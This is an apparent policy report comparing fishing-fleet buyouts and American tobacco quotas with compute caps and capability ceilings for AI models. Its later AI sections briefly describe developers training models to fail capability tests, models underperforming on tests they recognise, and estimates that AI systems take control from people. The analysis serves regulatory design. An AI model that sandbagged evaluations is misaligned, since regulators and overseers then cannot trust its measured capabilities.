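Without the buyout, the fleet's fishing power would have grown by about 18% in 5.5 years, so the fleet is still 15% less powerful than it would have been. The effect disappears completely only if other boats start fishing or the remaining boats improve faster than they would have without the buyout. If the buyout speeds up creep from 3% to 4% a year, the fleet returns to its old level in about four years, and after about 17 years it matches a fleet that never had a buyout.

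GAO's *Entry of Fishermen Limits Benefits of Buyback Programs* (2000), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, examined three fisheries where buyouts initially removed 10% to 24% of fishing capacity. The table shows how long creep alone would take to make up for those losses, using each fleet's share of the catch as a rough measure of fishing power.

| Buyout | Share of catch removed | Years at 2% creep | Years at 3% creep | Years at 5% creep |
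|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bering Sea pollock, 1998 | 10% | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| New England groundfish, 1995–98 | 19% | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Washington coastal and Columbia River salmon, 1995–96 | 24% | 14 | 9 | 6 |

Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery provides direct evidence about which boats leave in a buyout. A national buyout worth A$150 million removed 43 boats from the fishery in 2005 and 2006, and the active fleet fell from 89 boats in 2005 to 51 in 2007. *Impacts of Vessel Capacity Reduction Programs on Efficiency in Fisheries* (Pascoe, Coglan and colleagues, 2010) analysed 24,259 weekly catch records from 1995 to 2007. It scored each boat's efficiency by comparing its catch with what the best boats would have caught using the same engine power, net size and hours.

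The boats that stayed were on average more efficient than those that left. The fleet's average efficiency score rose from 0.736 in 1995–2000 to 0.793 in 2007, a gain of about 8%. Part of the gain came from less crowding on the fishing grounds. Crews also help each other find prawns, so a smaller fleet searches less well, but Pascoe and colleagues found that the reduction in crowding had a larger effect.

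The 8% gain is small compared with the cut in the fleet, since it lets 51 boats do the work of about 55. Some of the gain came from owners replacing old boats before the buyout. But the score leaves out the effect of bigger engines, and average engine power rose from 316 kilowatts in 1995 to 379 in 2007. The records end a year after the buyout, too early to show what owners did with their higher profits.

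Figures from the Chinese port city of Yantai suggest a stronger case of weak boats leaving first. Owners there gave up 784 boats, or 15% of the fleet, between 2015 and 2018. The *Joint assessment report of the effectiveness of buy-back scheme of China* puts the total engine power of these boats at 12,722 kilowatts, about 16 per boat. China's marine fleet averaged at least 64 kilowatts per boat in 2015. Yantai's boats may already have been smaller than average, but the national scheme favoured owners who caught little because it paid 5,000 yuan per kilowatt regardless of catch.

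### Idle licences and returning sellers

In New England, the US government paid $24.4 million between 1995 and 1998 to buy out 79 boats that caught groundfish such as cod and haddock. Owners had to surrender all their federal fishing permits and show that they had scrapped the boat, sunk it or put it to a use other than fishing. The 79 boats had landed about 15 million pounds of groundfish in 1996, 19% of the total, but they held less than 5% of the 1,763 permits. About half of all permit holders landed 1,000 pounds or less that year, many of them nothing, and any of them could start fishing more.

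By the time GAO reported, 62 previously inactive boats were catching groundfish. Judged by length, tonnage and engine power, they had over two-thirds of the capacity of the 79 boats the government had bought. But in 1998 they caught only 1.5 million pounds, about a tenth of what the 79 boats used to land. The catch is a better measure of what had happened so far, while the capacity is a warning about what could happen if fishing improved.

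Some sellers also went back to fishing, which the rules allowed. GAO interviewed 54 of the 73 sellers in early 2000 and found that 26 were still active in the groundfish fishery. Nine now fished mainly for lobster, which was overfished in much of the area, and only six had retired. Sellers had used buyout money to buy 12 fishing boats, nine of them mainly for groundfish. Eight of these boats landed 0.8 million pounds in 1996, under their previous owners, and 1.5 million in 1998.

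GAO calculated that idle permit holders and returning sellers had together undone about 15% of the reduction in catch. Most sellers who still held a permit said they were fishing less than before the buyout, so it did remove some fishing effort. GAO did not estimate how many idle permit holders would have started fishing without the buyout. The government later ran a second New England buyout aimed at underused permits.

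Washington State bought salmon permits but not boats. It paid about $9.3 million for 436 permits in 1995 and 1996, and about $4.7 million for another 391 in 1998. The state did not restrict idle permits, yet the reduction lasted through 1998, mainly because the salmon catch had fallen by 40% since 1994 and the fish had lost value. Of the 1,530 permits that remained in 1998, 892 caught nothing. GAO warned that their owners would have a reason to start fishing again if conditions improved.

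Many of the sellers took their boats to other states. GAO found 229 of them in the 1998 catch records of Oregon and Alaska. In Oregon, the sellers had increased their salmon catch by more than 70% since 1994. In Alaska, they caught less salmon than before but more than tripled their catch of other fish. A buyout can therefore look successful in its own fishery while moving some of the fishing elsewhere.

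When fish cross borders, other countries' boats can replace those removed by a buyout. After Italy bought out boats that caught Mediterranean swordfish with driftnets, other countries' fleets expanded. A scheme for Japanese and Taiwanese tuna longliners had the same problem because owners in countries outside the scheme added longliners, especially ones under 24 metres. *Buybacks in Fisheries* still considers the tuna scheme more successful than Italy's because more than one country took part, and argues that wider participation would have helped more.

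### Higher profits and the hope of another buyout

Owners who stay after a buyout often have more money to invest and a reason to spend it on whatever the rules don't limit. Owners in Australia's South East Trawl Fishery sold idle licences to the government and apparently put the money into their active boats. In Britain, the government paid for boats to leave the fleet while the industry ran training programmes to make crews more efficient.

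China's buyout was far larger. In 2003 the government set out to remove 30,000 boats and 1.27 million kilowatts of engine power by 2010. The marine fleet shrank from about 225,000 boats in 2003 to about 156,000 in 2018, but its total engine power kept rising until 2015, when it reached 14.42 million kilowatts. In Zhoushan, an important fishing city in Zhejiang province, the number of boats fell by 14.9% between 2007 and 2016 while their total horsepower rose by 17.5%, so the average boat had 38% more engine power. The remaining owners added more engine power than the departing boats took away, though engine power is only part of fishing power.

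The government was also paying owners to keep fishing. *Fisheries Subsidies Reform in China* (Wang, 2023) describes fuel subsidies that began in 2006 and depended on a boat's engine power, its gear and the price of fuel. Owners who accepted a buyout gave up these payments, so high subsidies discouraged them from accepting. In 2016 the government cut the fuel subsidies and raised the buyout price, and the fleet's total engine power began to fall.

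Wang used differences in the size of the subsidy cuts to measure their effect on Zhejiang's large trawlers. Owners who faced larger cuts were more likely to scrap their boats, especially if the boats were old or small. But scrapping a boat did not necessarily reduce the fleet, because China caps total engine power and a departing owner could sell the right to use that power to someone building another boat.

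The higher buyout price gave owners a reason to let the government retire those rights instead. Wang concludes that the buyout caused most of the reduction in capacity, and that the subsidy cuts might have achieved nothing without it. Since old and small boats were the most likely to leave, fishing power probably fell by less than engine power.

#### Paying owners to expect payment

Owners who expect another buyout may make investments that would otherwise lose money. For example, an owner would not normally buy a bigger engine if it cost $100,000 and added only $90,000 of profit over ten years. But a 25% chance that the government will later pay $60,000 more for the boat because of the engine adds an expected $15,000, enough to make the purchase worthwhile. Economists call this moral hazard, where protection from a loss encourages people to take the risk.

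There is anecdotal evidence of a related effect in Norway, where boat owners had a preliminary plan to finance a buyout themselves but dropped it when they learned that the government was willing to pay.

The OECD adds that continuous buyout funding raises the price of boats and licences, because buyers pay for the profits they expect a smaller fleet to earn. This makes later buyouts more expensive, and the government has to keep buying boats to keep up with creep. Holding several rounds does help officials learn what boats are worth and owners learn what bids are realistic. Texas had held 12 rounds for its shrimp licences when *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* appeared. The survey suggests announcing in advance that payments will fall over time, to discourage owners from waiting for a better price.

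### Two buyouts whose gains lasted longer

The Bering Sea buyout removed only about 10% of the pollock fleet's capacity, but the remaining owners did not rebuild it. Under a 1998 law, the government bought nine of the 30 factory trawlers, ships that catch pollock and process it on board, for $90.2 million. The pollock industry had to repay $75 million of this as a loan. Eight of the nine ships were scrapped, and the law barred the ninth from ever fishing in US waters. It also barred new factory trawlers except as replacements and limited what the remaining ships could do in other fisheries.

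The law also helped the owners of the remaining 21 ships form a cooperative, which received a fixed amount of pollock and divided it among its members. With its share guaranteed, a member gained nothing from a faster ship. In 1999 the cooperative left four ships idle and still caught its full allocation, according to GAO. The fleet was therefore still too large after the buyout, and its owners shrank it further without being paid to.

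#### The Pacific groundfish buyout of 2003

The buyout of trawlers that caught sole, sablefish and rockfish off California, Oregon and Washington came three years after the government declared the fishery a disaster. For $46 million, it retired 91 boats and 239 fishing permits, including some for crab and shrimp. Taxpayers paid $10 million, and the industry took out a 30-year loan for the other $36 million, to be repaid through fees on its landings. In a vote on the loan, 85% were in favour. The government permanently barred the 91 boats from all commercial fishing.

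Officials ranked the bids by how much revenue each boat had earned for every dollar its owner asked, and accepted 91 of 108. This seems to have prevented the weakest boats from selling first. Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico (2026) report in *Who benefits from capacity reduction programs?* that the buyout retired about a third of the active trawlers, and that those boats had earned 40% of all trawlers' revenue in 2002. If the remaining boats' fishing power grew by 3% a year, they would need about 17 years to make up for a 40% loss of fishing power.

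The government was also planning to give each owner a fixed share of the catch, a system known as catch shares, which began in 2011. At the time of the buyout, it announced that these shares would depend only on catches up to 2003, so owners could not earn a larger share by fishing harder afterwards.

Strabo and colleagues followed 70 trawlers that fished for groundfish every year from 1994 to 2010, and compared them by how much of their home port's fishing the buyout had removed. For each percentage point removed, the remaining boats' yearly revenue rose by about 1.4%, which compounds to 47% at the average reduction of 27.7%. The boats made about as many trips as before, but their groundfish catch per trip more than doubled. The gains began immediately and lasted through 2010.

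Strabo and colleagues take this as evidence that creep did not cancel out the benefits, and credit the announcement about catch shares. Their evidence is indirect because they observed revenue rather than investment, so owners may still have spent some of the gain on better gear. The rise in catch per trip also means the remaining boats took over some of the retired boats' fishing. Less crowding and local fish recovery could explain that rise without any new equipment.

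After fees and running costs, the 70 trawlers gained an estimated $23.9 million over seven years, or $4.66 for every dollar they paid in fees. But the fees had not yet covered the full cost of the loan. The return was $1.52 for every dollar of the yearly payments needed to clear it. Boats from ports where the buyout removed more than 40% of groundfish revenue gained about $600,000 each, while boats from ports that lost less than 10% were about $10,000 worse off.

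Catch shares make the effect of the buyout hard to isolate after 2010. *Can vessel buybacks pay off* (Holland, Steiner and Warlick, 2017) estimated what the remaining owners earned from the share of the catch that would have gone to the 91 retired boats. From 2009 to 2014, they earned $4.0 million to $6.4 million a year from it after running costs, well above the $2.3 million to $2.9 million needed each year to repay the groundfish part of the loan. After fixed costs such as maintenance and gear were also subtracted, their annual earnings from it averaged $2.4 million from 2011 to 2014, but were only $1.2 million to $1.4 million in the two years before catch shares began.

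Outside the whiting fishery, average profit per boat rose from $26,800 in 2009–2010 to $58,400 in 2011–2014, while the number of active boats fell from 119 in 2009 to 83 in 2014. Holland and colleagues did not estimate how much of the increase came from catch shares, so the later profits are evidence about the buyout and catch shares combined. The 2004–2010 results are better evidence about the buyout itself, although owners already knew then that catch shares were planned.

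### The surveys' verdicts and the conditions for success

Holland, Gudmundsson and Gates (1999), in *Do fishing vessel buyback programs work*, reviewed schemes around the world and concluded that buyouts are generally not an effective way to solve the problems they target, though good design can improve them. Ten years later the OECD was more favourable, calling buyouts useful in certain circumstances. The 1999 review appeared just after the Bering Sea cooperative began and four years before the Pacific groundfish buyout.

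The OECD recommends that governments hold only one buyout, as part of a wider reform, so that owners do not plan around future buyouts. It advises them to buy both idle and active licences, stop bought-out boats from returning to the same fishery or moving to others, and make those who benefit pay part of the cost. GAO made similar recommendations, but also wanted officials to reduce the incentive for remaining owners to build up their boats, which a ban on returning sellers does not address.

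Governments may not want to follow this advice when a buyout is meant to help fishermen in trouble. The US Department of Commerce said that the New England and Washington schemes were partly disaster relief, and that it could have provided the relief without reducing capacity. When GAO reported, federal officials were drafting restrictions on new entrants and larger boats for buyouts intended mainly to cut capacity. They planned no rule against returning sellers or idle permits for disaster-relief buyouts. GAO replied that, without such limits, fishermen would keep expanding their boats and racing for a shrinking number of fish.

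Both of the longer-lasting American cases combined the buyout with a fixed share of the catch for each owner. These shares were already in place in the Bering Sea and were promised in the Pacific. Australia also made its help to the prawn fleet conditional on a later move to such shares. A buyout may make it easier to agree on shares. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* reports that individual shares would have been unimaginable in the Pacific groundfish fishery before the buyout, when owners were struggling to pay their mortgages. Afterwards, a smaller and more profitable group of owners helped to design a share system.

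## Limits on results instead of inputs in farming, fishing and AI

Limits on boats, engine power or days at sea are input limits because they restrict what goes into fishing. A result limit restricts what comes out, such as the weight of the catch or the crop. Better equipment lets producers catch or grow more under the same input limit, whereas under a result limit it lets them reach the same ceiling with less work. American tobacco growers worked under an input limit and then a result limit, on the same farms and with the same crop, so their record allows an unusually direct comparison.

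### American tobacco, from acres to pounds

The US government began limiting tobacco production in the 1930s to raise farmers' incomes, not to reduce smoking. Smokers buy almost as much when prices rise, so growers as a group earn more from a smaller crop, according to the overview published with Grise's *Tobacco* (1995). An acreage allotment limited how much land a farm could plant with tobacco. Until the early 1960s, new growers had to buy or rent land that had an allotment.

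Growers responded by getting more tobacco from each acre. They planted better varieties and used more fertiliser, pesticide, labour and machinery. The table shows the result for all American tobacco.

| Year | Acres planted | Pounds per acre | Crop (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1,599,000 | 1,269 | 2,030 |
| 1964 | 1,078,000 | 2,067 | 2,228 |
| 1988 | 634,000 | 2,160 | 1,370 |

Between 1950 and 1964, the area planted with flue-cured tobacco, the main cigarette type, shrank by a third, yet the crop grew by a tenth. Congress therefore added a limit in pounds in April 1965. Under *Public Law 89-12* (U.S. Congress, 1965), officials also adjusted a farm's acreage if it had sold more or less than its quota. Limits on burley, the other main cigarette type, switched to pounds in 1971.

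Tobacco yields almost stopped growing after the rules changed in 1965. *The Effect of Government Policy on Flue-Cured Tobacco Yields* (Foster and Babcock, 1990) found that North Carolina's yields rose by 3.8% a year up to 1964 and by 0.8% a year afterwards. Yields of the state's corn, whose rules did not change, showed no similar break. *Commodity Policy, Price Incentives, and the Growth in Per-Acre Yields* (Foster and Babcock, 1993) allowed for rainfall, prices and the technology available from research stations. It estimated that tobacco yields grew by 4.3% a year under acreage limits, dropped by 12% in 1965, and then grew by 0.5% a year. With yields growing at 4.3% a year, the government would have had to halve the permitted acreage about every 16 years to keep total output from rising.

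The price of land explains much of the change. Under the acreage limit, growers could plant tobacco only on allotted land, which rented for about $579 an acre in 1964 (in 1977 dollars), so it paid to get as much as possible from each acre. After 1965 the limit applied to pounds, and growers could use ordinary farmland at about $45 an acre. Extra pounds now required extra quota, so growers had less reason to spend money on higher yields. In the earlier study, Foster and Babcock also expected plant breeders to work more on leaf quality and disease resistance than on yield.

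The switch in rules was only part of the cause. Research stations were also producing new yield-raising methods more slowly, and the estimate of how farmers responded to those methods after 1965 is imprecise. Minimum standards for new varieties, introduced in 1964, may have slowed yield growth too, but they can't explain the sudden drop in 1965 because they would have taken years to affect farmers' fields.

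Foster and Babcock mention a similar case in Australia, which limited the number of laying hens in 1972. Farmers got 9.5% more eggs from each hen.

### How the tobacco limit ended

The limit in pounds applied only to American tobacco. Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra (2009), in *The Post-Buyout Experience*, report that foreign leaf made up 38% of the tobacco in American-made cigarettes in 1995 and nearly 60% in 2004. As demand for American leaf fell, the government cut the flue-cured quota by 47% and the burley quota by 54% between 1996 and 2004. Growers who had already paid for barns and machinery bid against each other to rent the remaining quota, which raised their costs and made American leaf even less competitive.

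Much of that rent went to people who did not farm. In the areas sampled for GAO's *Tobacco Program's Production Rights and Effects on Competition*, growers owned only 40% of the farms with allotments and quotas. Most owners were retired farmers, widows of farmers, or people with other jobs, such as doctors and truck drivers. Many growers came to support ending the system.

Congress ended tobacco quotas in October 2004. According to *Tobacco Quota Buyout* (Womach, 2005), quota owners received $7 for each pound of their 2002 quota and active growers received $3, for a total of about $9.6 billion over ten years. Tobacco manufacturers and importers paid for the buyout, at roughly five cents per pack of cigarettes. About 416,000 people owned quota, but only 57,000 of them grew tobacco. From 2005, anyone could grow any amount of tobacco anywhere.

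The tobacco buyout paid all holders and abolished the limit, whereas a fishing buyout pays some licence holders to leave and keeps the limit on the rest. Anti-smoking groups had joined the campaign for the tobacco buyout in the hope that Congress would also let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, but legislators dropped that part. The limit had lasted for decades because it made its holders richer, and it ended when it stopped doing so, which had little to do with the harm that tobacco causes.

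Dohlman and colleagues found that tobacco production fell sharply at first after the limit ended, as prices dropped by about 20% and more than half of tobacco farms stopped growing the crop within a year. The average flue-cured farm had 32 acres of tobacco in 2004 and 84 in 2007. Womach had reported that economists expected production to grow.

### Catch quotas and the race for fish

Fisheries regulators can set a total allowable catch, the most that a fleet may take from a stock in a year. Better boats then reach the total in fewer days but do not catch more fish. Efficiency gains still matter indirectly, because scientists who do not correct for them may overestimate the stock, leading regulators to set the total too high.

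When a single catch limit covers the whole fleet, every skipper races to catch as much as possible before the limit is reached and the season closes, so owners buy faster and bigger boats. By the early 1990s, Alaska's halibut season had shrunk to a few days a year. *Quantifying the economic effects of different fishery management regimes* (2023) compares two similar reef fisheries in the southeastern United States. The one without individual quotas had a race at the start of each season, frequent closures and an oversized fleet that burned hundreds of thousands of gallons of extra fuel.

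Catch shares deal with the race by dividing the total among owners in advance. Under the most common type, the individual transferable quota, an owner holds a fixed percentage of the total and can lease or sell it. Because their share is guaranteed, owners can wait for good prices or safe weather. Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017) reports on a study of 39 US fisheries by economists at Duke University. One of the economists, writing for the government's Sea Grant programme, explains that they matched each fishery that adopted catch shares with a similar one that did not, and compared how each spread its catch over the year. On average, catch shares slowed the race. The exceptions were some fisheries with several species, where fishermen caught minor species faster to leave time for the valuable ones.

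Catch limits can protect fish stocks without being divided into individual shares. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives*, a study of bottom-living fish off western North America, found that regulators generally kept stocks within their targets with or without shares, as long as the total catch limit followed scientific advice and officials enforced it.

Europe's fisheries provide weak evidence that catch limits work better than input limits. Regulators mainly use catch limits in the Northeast Atlantic and input limits in the Mediterranean, and the Northeast Atlantic fleets depended much less on overfished stocks, according to figures from Bastardie and colleagues. But the figures for the two regions count different things, and the Mediterranean has many small boats and landing places that would make any rule hard to enforce.

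#### Where catch quotas fail

Officials usually count the fish that a boat brings ashore, but the stock also loses the fish that crews throw back dead. A crew that has filled its cod quota may keep fishing for haddock and throw the cod away. *Benchmarking global fisheries discards* notes that monitoring has traditionally covered only the fish that crews keep, so the total number killed is uncertain.

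Stricter enforcement can make this worse. *Hind-Casting the Quantity and Composition of Discards by Mixed Demersal Fisheries* describes how North Sea crews illegally landed valuable species whose quotas had run out. When governments licensed fish buyers and sellers, crews were more likely to get caught, so they discarded these fish instead. This made the records more accurate but did not save the fish. The European Union has since required boats to land the regulated species they catch, which only works if somebody can see what happens at sea.

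The people who monitor results also come under pressure. Some regulators set quotas for bycatch, the animals that crews catch by accident, and reaching a quota can close a fishery. *Phylogeny explains capture mortality of sharks and rays in pelagic longline fisheries* warns that these quotas expose observers on board to coercion, corruption and danger, because their reports now cost the crew money. It suggests electronic monitoring instead.

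Tradable shares also tend to end up with fewer owners. In a computer model in *The dual impact of ecology and management on social incentives*, individual quotas favoured the most successful fishers when the fish stock shrank during the season. Less successful fishers took longer to fill their quotas, at a higher cost, which would encourage them to sell. Critics object that this concentration of ownership hands the fishery to corporations. Supporters see part of the change as a benefit, because a smaller fleet wastes less money and fuel.

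### Irrigation and the wrong quantity

Governments have often paid farmers to irrigate more efficiently, hoping to leave more water in rivers. Suppose a farmer takes 100 units of water from a river and floods the fields. The crop uses 60, which evaporate, and 40 seep back into the river or the groundwater. The government pays for drip pipes that deliver 90% of the water to the crop. If the farmer still takes 100 units, the crops can use 90, enough to water 50% more land. Only 10 units flow back, so people downstream get 30 fewer.

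Even a farmer who plants no extra land may save no water. The old fields now need only 67 units from the river, but just 7 flow back, so the farm still uses up 60.

Grafton, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *The Paradox of Irrigation Efficiency*, concluded that higher efficiency rarely reduces how much water farms consume. They recommended that governments keep accounts of where water goes and cap how much farmers take. In the example, a cap of 100 units would not have protected the river, because the farmer took 100 units before and after. The cap would have to limit the water that crops use up, which is harder to measure because a pump meter does not record how much water later flows back.

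Australia's federal government bought water rights from willing farmers in the Murray–Darling Basin, the country's main farming region, and also subsidised better irrigation equipment. Grafton and Wheeler (2018), in *Economics of Water Recovery in the Murray-Darling Basin*, found that the purchases were much more cost-effective than the subsidies, which reduced the water flowing back to rivers and aquifers. More than ten years after the programme began, they could find no basin-wide relationship between the water the government had recovered and the flow at the river's mouth. Wheeler and colleagues (2020) found that irrigators in the basin who received equipment subsidies increased the water they took by 21–28% relative to those who did not.

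A water buyout has the same weakness as a buyout of idle fishing licences. If the seller would not have used the water, the government pays but water use does not fall.

### A limit on what an AI model can do

The equivalent for AI is a legal ceiling on measured capability. A regulator would choose a set of tests and a maximum score, and forbid developers to release, use or further improve a model that exceeds it. Efficiency gains would not raise this ceiling. If methods became three times as efficient, a developer would reach it with a third of the compute. As with tobacco after 1965, the incentive to improve methods would also change. A company at the ceiling could use a better method only to cut costs, whereas under a compute cap it could use one to train a more capable model. Research would continue because lower costs would still be profitable.

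According to Heim and Koessler, capability tests and risk estimates track danger better than training compute does, but they are much harder to carry out and come later.

In its 2026 proposals for pacing American companies, the AI Futures Project suggests measuring models with a general index that combines many tests, such as Epoch AI's. Ideally, the index would give more weight to dangerous abilities, especially the ability to automate AI research, and some of its questions would be kept private. The regulator could then forbid companies to do AI research with any model above a certain score, and perhaps raise that score over time.

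If a limit applied only to release, a company could still use a more capable model in its own research, where it could speed up the search for better methods. A limit on internal use would cover that case, but auditors would have to see what the company's staff do with its models every day.

#### Capability is known only after training

Before a training run, a developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do. Tobacco growers likewise could not know the size of a harvest before it came in, so the government let them sell up to 110% of their quota and deducted the excess from the next year's. Surplus tobacco in a barn is harmless, but staff can misuse a model above the ceiling, or thieves can copy it, before anyone has tested it.

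Developers can reduce this risk by testing a model at intervals during training and stopping when it nears the ceiling. The AI Futures Project also wants companies to have explicit plans for a run that produces a more capable model than expected. But a test during pre-training gives little indication of what later training stages will add, as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 shows.

#### Developers can game the tests

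At present developers want high scores, and some may tune their models to published questions. If there were a ceiling on scores, they would want low scores on the tests that count. Keeping questions private works well against memorised answers, but less well against a model trained to fail a whole class of tasks. A model that can recognise a test might also do badly without anyone having trained it to.

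The AI Futures Project proposes training models further on the tested tasks and searching the company's research records as a remedy. This would make capability testing much more intrusive than counting FLOP. It also depends on auditors who can resist pressure, which is hard when a report can shut down a business, as the experience of fisheries observers shows.

#### Testers may miss what a model can do

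Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools and further training. Testers have limited time, so a low score may mean only that they did not find the right method. Heim and Koessler report a five- to twentyfold gain from post-training, which equals about one and a half to nearly three years of progress if efficiency triples every year. A regulator would therefore have to set the ceiling well below the level it considers dangerous. This margin matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can keep improving them after release.

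Another answer is to put the burden of proof on the developer. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although it had not established that the model had done so. A legal ceiling could likewise count uncertain cases as over the limit. That would make the rule safer but also block some harmless models.

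#### Which capability to limit

A ceiling on a model's score on a general index would restrict models for being good at mathematics or translation. A ceiling on specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking or designing pathogens, would come closer to what governments worry about, but a model could still be dangerous in a way that nobody had thought to test. Revising an index can also widen the gaps between the same models' scores, as happened with Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026. A law that fixed a maximum score would therefore need a rule for converting old scores into new ones.

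The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's work over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum based on a weighted average of their estimates. In the group's example, an unrestrained race would carry a 75% chance that AI systems permanently take control from people. Limits that still kept the United States ahead of China would cut this to about 40%, or roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. The group calls this enormously high, and notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

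Unlike a compute cap or a capability ceiling, a risk limit would reward a company for using a safer method even if it was ten times less efficient. But nobody can check a risk estimate against a record of past disasters. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to call their systems safe, and warns that a badly run scheme could crowd out rules that are harder to game.

#### What governments and companies do now

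Neither the EU nor any US state caps the general capability of AI models. The EU's AI Act requires tests but sets no maximum score. Anthropic's proposal to let the US government block models that fail third-party tests would amount to a limit on results at release. The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 also applied to a finished model, but it used export controls rather than a fixed standard.

Compute would still serve as a first filter under any of these schemes. Heim and Koessler would also let regulators require precautions based on compute alone, as long as developers could have them lifted once tests showed they were unnecessary. Congress similarly kept the acreage allotments when it added the limit in pounds in 1965. A government could forbid training runs above a certain size by default and permit a larger one when the developer's previous models had stayed well below the capability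 ceiling.

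## What the fishing and farming evidence shows about AI training

Boat owners and farmers offset many input limits by getting more from each boat, acre or hen. Some differences between AI training and these industries make offsetting more likely, while others make it less likely.

| | Fishing and farming | AI training | Offsetting in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Typically 2–4% a year | About 1.6× to 10× a year | Much more likely |
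| Source of better methods | Mostly outside the limit | Partly experiments that use the capped compute | Less likely if the cap covers all compute |
| What accumulates | Overfishing leaves fewer fish | Models and methods last and can be copied | More likely |
| Entry | A boat and a permit | Thousands of chips, for now | Less likely at first |
| Licence holders | Dozens to many thousands | About five leading developers | Less likely if the rule binds |
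| What officials can count | Boats and days, but not skill or all gear | Every operation the law covers | Less likely |
| Undoing a failure | Fish can breed back | Nobody can recall published weights | No less likely, and costlier |

### Speed

American tobacco yields grew by 4.3% a year while the government limited acres, which is fast compared with fishing fleets. The slowest measured rate of improvement for AI pre-training as a whole, from *pretraining progress is mostly data*, is 1.57× a year. That is 57% growth, 13 times the tobacco rate. At the usual estimate of 3× a year, a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A fleet of 10,000 boats whose fishing power rose by 3% a year would still need about 9,400 boats after two years to catch the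 same share of the fish.

An AI regulator therefore has much less time to react than a fisheries regulator. If officials review a fishing limit every five years, fishing power rises by 16% between reviews. AI methods, improving 3× a year, gain that much in seven weeks.

The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, because a boat with twice the fishing power catches twice as much from the same stock, but a model with twice the effective compute is not twice as capable. By Mertens and colleagues' estimate, tripling a model's effective compute would raise its score on a broad knowledge test from 50% to about 59%, and removing 30% of its compute would lower the score from 50% to 47%. A modest cut therefore has little effect even before developers start to make up for it.

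### Where better methods come from

A limit on fishing boats does not slow the companies that make engines, satellites and echo-sounders. But AI developers under a compute cap find many of the new methods themselves, and they need compute to test them. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that progress depends on experimental compute, a cap on total compute would also slow efficiency gains. A cap on the compute used in any single training run would slow them much less, because the innovations in Barnett's count needed far less compute than a frontier training run.

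AI also differs from fishing because a model can write and test code for its successor. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that each model speeds up work on the next, so developers cover the last fifth of the distance to a dangerous capability faster than the fifth before it. It concludes that a pause should begin at a low level of capability, because anyone who breaks a pause at a high level has better models to help them. A cap would leave existing models available, so at least part of this effect would continue.

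A limit can also give people a new reason to look for better methods. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* compares compute thresholds with American rules that regulate banks according to their capital. It argues that companies do not usually shrink to avoid such rules, because they generally want to grow. But they already want to spend less on compute, and a threshold gives them one more reason.

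Acreage limits gave tobacco growers an extra incentive to raise yields, and they had little reason to do so once acres no longer limited them. A compute cap would probably add less incentive in AI, because developers already search hard for efficiency gains without one.

### Fish run out, while capability accumulates

Overfishing partly limits itself, because boats catch less per day as the stock shrinks. AI training has no similar limit, because a trained model stays as capable as it was, its owner can copy it at almost no cost, and developers can use it to train later models.

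Easy improvements can run out, though. Economists call this "fishing out", because each discovery leaves fewer easy ones for later researchers. Developers can make some gains only once, and Tadepalli's two examples are removing duplicated text from web data and correcting the balance between model size and training text. Another is filtering a fixed archive of web pages, which *pretraining progress is mostly data* calls "consumption of a finite stock".

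This depletion slows future gains, but developers keep the methods they have already found. Any number of them can use a published method without leaving less for others. Unlike a shrinking fish stock, which hurts every boat, a shrinking stock of undiscovered methods hurts only the search for new ones.

### Who can enter, and how many developers there are

Outsiders weakened many fishing limits by building boats just under the regulated length, reviving idle permits or fishing under another country's flag. Frontier AI is much harder to enter. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) point out that officials can detect compute, measure it and deny people access to it, and that only a few companies make the advanced chips. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats compute as almost the reverse of a shared resource, because it is so easy to meter and withhold that a few owners will normally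 control it unless somebody deliberately sets up a way to share it.

Efficiency gains and copying lower this barrier. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but the best Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months. With a sixteenth of the compute and equally good methods, Chinese developers would be two and a half years behind, at a rate of 3× a year. The comparison is rough because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers.

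Copying explains part of the difference. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not follow American work. It calls this practice "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. Drafting includes distilling models, using published methods, buying training tasks and stealing secrets.

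*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, whereas New England's groundfish fishery alone had 1,763 permits. The report suggests that, with so few laboratories, a government agency might assess them faster than a new industry of private assessors could. Belfield adds that companies able to do frontier training runs do them only once or twice a year, so inspectors could examine every run.

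Companies can still race when there are only a few of them. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. It notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Six American companies have signed a White House accord on superintelligence, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* says nothing in it legally compels them to change. The Bering Sea pollock cooperative stopped its members' race by guaranteeing each a share of the fish, but AI companies are competing for the lead, which a regulator cannot guarantee to all of them.

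### What officials can count

The British formula for a boat's capacity left out nets and electronics. A count of FLOP doesn't leave out anything comparable within a training run, because every operation adds to the total, whichever chip performs it. But the law may cover only some operations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* describes companies turning from larger pre-training runs to reasoning at the time of use, which a cap on pre-training would not limit. Similarly, Pacific tuna captains recorded time as travel that they would once have counted as fishing.

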